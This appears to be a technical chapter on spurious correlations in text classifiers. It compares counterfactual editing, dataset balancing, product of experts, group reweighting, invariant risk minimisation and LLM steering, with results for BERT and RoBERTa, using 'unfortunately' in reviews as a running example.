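| Model | Training data | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | original, 500 items | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT | mirrored, 500 items | 74.3 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| BERT | mirrored, 1,000 items | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
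| RoBERTa | original, 500 items | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa | mirrored, 500 items | 86.1 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa | mirrored, 1,000 items | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

Mirroring narrowed the gap between easy and hard items, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the easy ones. With the same amount of training data, accuracy on the hard items rose by 0.9 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa, much less than the variation between runs. The larger gains with 1,000 items may come from the extra data. The models lost most of the advantage that the cues had given them and showed little sign of having learned more about causes.

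Mirroring "unfortunately" in product reviews would take less work because only the reviews that contain the word need a counterpart. In the hypothetical shop where 48 of 50 such reviews are negative, writers would have to add 46 positive ones. If they often reused the story of a customer who regretted waiting a year, "waited" would become a cue for positive reviews.

### Editing examples to change the label

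Another approach is to ask people for the smallest edit that changes an example's label, then train on both versions. (Edits that test a model's reliance on a cue keep the label instead.) In one pair, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis that the two children "are eating something", but changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis a contradiction. All the other words now appear with both labels, which should teach a model to ignore irrelevant ones such as "lady".

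But the edit also makes "two" look irrelevant, although changing it to "three" would have produced a contradiction too. Joshi and He (2021) analyse this problem in a linear model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. If the edits cover every feature that determines the label, the model learns to ignore the spurious features. But a relevant feature that nobody edits looks like a spurious one, and when the edits cover too little of the relevant signal, the model does worse than it would have without them.

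They found the same thing in real data. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI examples and 700 edited versions in which people had only inserted words, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The first model did better on new insertions (79.3% against 74.9%). It did worse on edits that replaced a word (67.8% against 75.2%) and much worse on edits that changed a negation (55.0% against 69.3%).

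Mixing several kinds of edit helped only while the training set was small. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data gave better results on MNLI. Stronger models also benefited less. Replacing ordinary examples with the same number of edited ones raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

The edits even strengthened a known cue. Hypotheses with a negation were more often contradictions after editing, presumably because adding "not" is as convenient for an editor as it was for the original SNLI writers. Joshi and He found that training on edited data lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions.

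Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, argue that counterfactual data augmentation can also fail because the editor may have to guess the context of the text. An editor who deletes "unfortunately" from "Unfortunately, the case is black" has to decide what the customer would otherwise have thought of the case. If editors always choose the most likely context, the edited data will reflect their expectations, and a classifier trained on that data may still fail when the data change.

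### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and colleagues worked out when edits remove an association between a word and a label. The key quantity is the *edit sensitivity* *s*, the probability that an edit changes the label, given that the word is in the edited text. The simplest case is a word that the editor leaves in place. If a share *p* of the original texts with the word are positive, the share among the edited texts is

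p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

After editing, the share of reviews containing a cue that are negative equals one half only if the original share, *p*, was already one half or if *s*, the fraction of edits that change the label, is one half. Suppose 96% of the reviews with "unfortunately" are negative. If the edits never change the label, the share stays at 96%. If they always change it, the share falls to 4%, and the word becomes an equally strong cue for positive reviews. If they change it half the time, the share is 50% and the association disappears.

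The full result also covers words that editors add or remove, and it allows one other solution, flipping every feature in every edit, which for text would mean inserting every missing word into every example. The proof also assumes that the chance of a label change does not depend on which words change. In real language it does, since replacing "amazing" is more likely to reverse a film review's label than replacing "film". Gardner and colleagues therefore offer the result as a guideline, recommending that editors change the label about half the time and keep measuring the associations during data collection.

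They checked the guideline on two edited datasets. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, the median sensitivity was 0.43, and after editing almost no word was significantly associated with an answer. In the IMDB film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the words' associations changed little, presumably because editors made swaps such as "amazing" to "awful", which leave both words with their usual labels.

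Every edited question in Balanced COPA has the opposite answer from its original. The training set includes both versions, so their opposite associations between cues and answers cancel. The rule doesn't cover this case because it describes edited examples on their own.

### The limits of balancing

Removing every association between single words and labels still leaves combinations of words that can predict the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four reviews in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and so misread "not very good".

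One could balance word pairs too, by adding "very good" with a negative label and so on, but then a model could no longer learn sentiment from the data. In general, a model can learn nothing from a dataset that balances every combination of words up to the length of its longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the spurious associations and keep the useful ones. They also doubt that one should look for such a level, because readers need default assumptions when a text leaves things out.

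Their alternative is to let a model decline to answer. They gave RoBERTa, trained on SST-2, the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which does not reveal whether the writer was pleased. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and "great" or "surprise" was among the three most influential words. An option to abstain would remove the incentive to guess from such words. They acknowledge that this is one example, but it closely resembles the problem with "unfortunately".

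Balancing can also take a lot of work, even when no annotator is involved. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses computer-generated logic puzzles that each list some facts and rules and ask whether a statement follows from them. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the logic itself makes a large number of rules a cue for the answer "true". In one set, 92.7% of the puzzles with 80 rules had that answer.

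BERT learned to use the number of rules in a puzzle as a cue to the answer. Zhang and colleagues balanced the answers for each number of rules up to 80 and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the hardest puzzles in a second set, generated by a different procedure, rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. To keep the training set at its original size, they had to generate ten times as many puzzles and discard most of them.

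The cost follows from a simple calculation. If a cue goes with one label in a share *p* of cases, a balanced sample can keep all the cases with the other label and an equal number of the rest, or 2(1 − *p*) of the total. One therefore needs at least 1 / (2(1 − *p*)) times as much data:

| What the puzzles have in common | Share with answer "true" | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
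| the same, and a similar average rule length | 97.5% | 20 times |
| the same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

If 96% of the reviews containing "unfortunately" have the same label, the shop would need 12.5 times as much data to balance the labels and still have 50 reviews with the word. Without the extra data, it could keep only four of its current 50.

### Product of experts

Some researchers leave the data as they are and change the training. In a *product of experts*, a small model sees only the cues and gives each label a probability p_c, while the main model sees the whole text and gives each label a probability p_m. Training combines them by multiplication:

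p(y | x) = p_m(y | x) · p_c(y | x) / Σ p_m(y′ | x) · p_c(y′ | x)

where the sum runs over all labels *y′*. The loss is −log p(y | x) for the correct label. At test time, the main model answers alone.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the main model's score for the correct label is p(y | x) − 1. Each example therefore pushes that score up in proportion to 1 − p(y | x), which is close to zero when the cue model already assigns the correct label a probability near 1.

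Suppose the cue model assigns 96% to "negative" for all 50 reviews with "unfortunately", while the main model still gives each label 50%. The combined probability of "negative" is then 96%. Each of the 48 negative reviews pushes the main model towards "negative" with a force of 0.04, for a total of 1.92. Each of the two positive reviews pushes the other way with a force of 0.96, also for a total of 1.92. The forces cancel, so the reviews don't train the main model to link the word to either label. In ordinary training, every review would push with a force of 0.5, for a total of 24 towards "negative" and 1 towards "positive".

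This is a drawback when the marker is meaningful, because the main model will miss complaints that only the marker conveys, such as the one about the black case. The model also learns little from other evidence in the 48 negative reviews, such as broken hinges, because these reviews now have almost no weight.

### Reweighting groups

Group methods divide the training data by label and by whether the cue is present, so two sentiment labels and one marker give four groups. Training can then weight the groups equally or, in Group DRO, minimise the highest loss among them. In *deep feature reweighting*, researchers train a model in the ordinary way and then retrain only its last layer on groups of equal size.

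All of these methods require knowing which examples belong to which group. "Just train twice" avoids this by training a first model, then giving the examples it got wrong more weight in a second round of training. When the first model makes few mistakes, there are few examples to reweight.

The whole approach is weak when groups are small. If the two positive reviews with "unfortunately" together count as much as the 48 negative ones, each positive review has 24 times the weight of a negative one. A large network can memorise the two reviews and so satisfy the training objective without learning anything about the word.

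Ravuru and Srivastava compared several of these methods on BERT and RoBERTa in 2026. They defined the groups with Python expressions that their UNMASK system had found and, in most cases, verified by editing examples. For natural language inference, they trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. For toxicity, they used CivilComments, in which comments that mention a religion, race or other identity are more often toxic than others. There they measured accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

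| Training | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | Toxicity, BERT | Toxicity, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Last layer retrained on equal groups | no better than ordinary | no better than ordinary | 71.8 | 72.1 |

The weighted product of experts gave the largest gain on HANS, 12.58 points for BERT, and lowered the MNLI score by at most 1.2 points. BERT's HANS result had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the three runs. RoBERTa gained only 4.08 points, from 74.48%. Ordinary RoBERTa did better than any version of BERT, so switching to a better pretrained model helped more than any remedy.

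The ranking reversed on toxicity, where retraining the last layer worked best and the weighted product of experts was the weakest of the three methods. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a frozen network cannot reweight the patterns that matter for natural language inference because those patterns are spread over three labels. RoBERTa started below BERT on toxicity but far above it on HANS, so stronger pretraining does not protect against every cue.

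The choice of cues also mattered, and the better choice depended on the method. With retraining of the last layer, UNMASK's patterns gave 71.8% on BERT, while the ten single words with the highest PMI gave 64.8%. With a product of experts, the single words did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%. Testing one method with one list of cues therefore provides little evidence about either.

They also applied the methods to the sentiment words in IMDB that BERT had not appeared to rely on. Accuracy was 92.07% with ordinary training, 91.85% after retraining the last layer and 92.04% with a product of experts. These similar scores are consistent with the model not using the words. But the test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so accuracy could have stayed level even if the model's reliance on the words had changed.

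### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) does not need a list of cues. It needs training data from at least two *environments*, meaning sources with the same task but different joint distributions of texts and labels, such as two shops. The idea is that a cue's association with the label will vary from one environment to another, while the real evidence will not. The usual version minimises

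Σ over environments e of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇ Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

Here Φ is the model, which outputs a score for each label, Rᵉ is its average loss in environment *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies all the scores. The gradient is zero if making the model more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. The penalty therefore grows when the model is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

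Suppose 91% of reviews with "unfortunately" are negative at one shop and 71% at another, and the model gives them all a log-odds score of 2 for "negative", which is a probability of 88%. That probability is slightly too low at the first shop, where the gradient is −0.06, and much too high at the second, where it is 0.34. No single score matches both rates, but a score of 0 makes both gradients zero, so a large λ pushes the model to ignore the word.

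Among reviews containing "unfortunately", the percentage that are negative can differ between two shops even if their customers use the word in the same way, because one shop has a larger share of negative reviews overall. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) would then penalise the marker even though its use is stable. When the label shapes the text, as with sentiment, the training environments should therefore have similar label shares.

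Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on three text-classification datasets. They planted shortcuts by three mechanisms, such as inserting a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They reversed the association in the test data. IRM did better than ordinary training there, by 6.9 to 58.1 points across all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism. It did worse on data like the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

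When the association was the same in both environments, IRM could not detect that it was unstable and behaved like ordinary training. This may be why MNLI's genres have worked poorly as environments in earlier studies. A hypothesis-only classifier does almost as well on new genres as on those it was trained on, so the cues hardly vary between genres. IRM did better when researchers built environments that differed in a known cue.

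The researchers then tried a cue with some meaning of its own. They inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones, and compared several values of λ.

| Training | Accuracy on shifted test data | Fall in accuracy when a misleading name appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 18.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 14.6 points |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 4.9 points |

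The small penalty left most of the reliance in place. The large one removed most of it, but accuracy on the original reviews, with no inserted name, fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The 4.9-point result also looks better than it is, because opposite effects on positive and negative reviews partly cancel. "Unfortunately" is stronger evidence of a reviewer's opinion than an actor's name is, so the choice of λ probably matters at least as much for that word.

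All of these experiments trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model, DistilBERT. IRM may behave differently when the whole network is trained, because a large network can satisfy the penalty without ignoring the cue.

### Correcting a finished model

People often use large language models as classifiers without training them on the task. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether clinical notes showed each of 16 diseases for which gender is irrelevant to diagnosis. Swapping a single gender word changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

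One method measures the model's preference between "yes" and "no" at each layer. It reinforces a preference that grows from an early layer to the last, opposes an early "yes" that does not grow, and otherwise leaves the answer unchanged. This fixed 17.7% of the errors and broke 1.3% of the correct answers, while asking the model to reason step by step fixed 35.7% and broke 47.5%. The share of answers that changed with the gender word was highest for hypertension, where the method reduced it from 53.5% to 38.0%. The method is easy to apply because it does not need to identify the cue, but much of the reliance remains.

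### Checks before intervening on a marker

Every remedy has drawbacks, so the first question is whether a marker needs one. For "unfortunately" in CR, the first step is to count the reviews that contain the word under each label. The 66 reviews in the DiscSense table are those for which a model predicted the word, so they don't provide this count. If the word is rare in the text, a classifier trained on CR had little chance to learn the association, and a remedy can change few of its answers.

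The prior should come from the same reviews as the count, because the DiscSense paper's priors are too low. The confidence also needs an interval. If a marker appeared in ten reviews, all negative, the Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100%, so the marker could still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

These counts describe the dataset, so anyone who intends to change a model should test that model too. BERT and RoBERTa, for example, learned from the same MNLI examples but relied on different patterns. To test a model's reliance on "unfortunately", one can delete the word from reviews that keep their label without it, have people confirm the labels, and compare the model's log-odds before and after the deletion. If the log-odds barely change, there is little to gain from retraining the model to ignore the word.

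If they do move, the team needs a test set in which the marker appears with both labels. It needs this set before choosing a remedy, because the ordinary test score may not change at all. The set should include favourable reviews that open with "unfortunately", which a model that relies on the word will misclassify, and reviews like the one about the black case, which a model that ignores the word will misclassify. With 100 reviews of each kind, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too large to show small differences between remedies.
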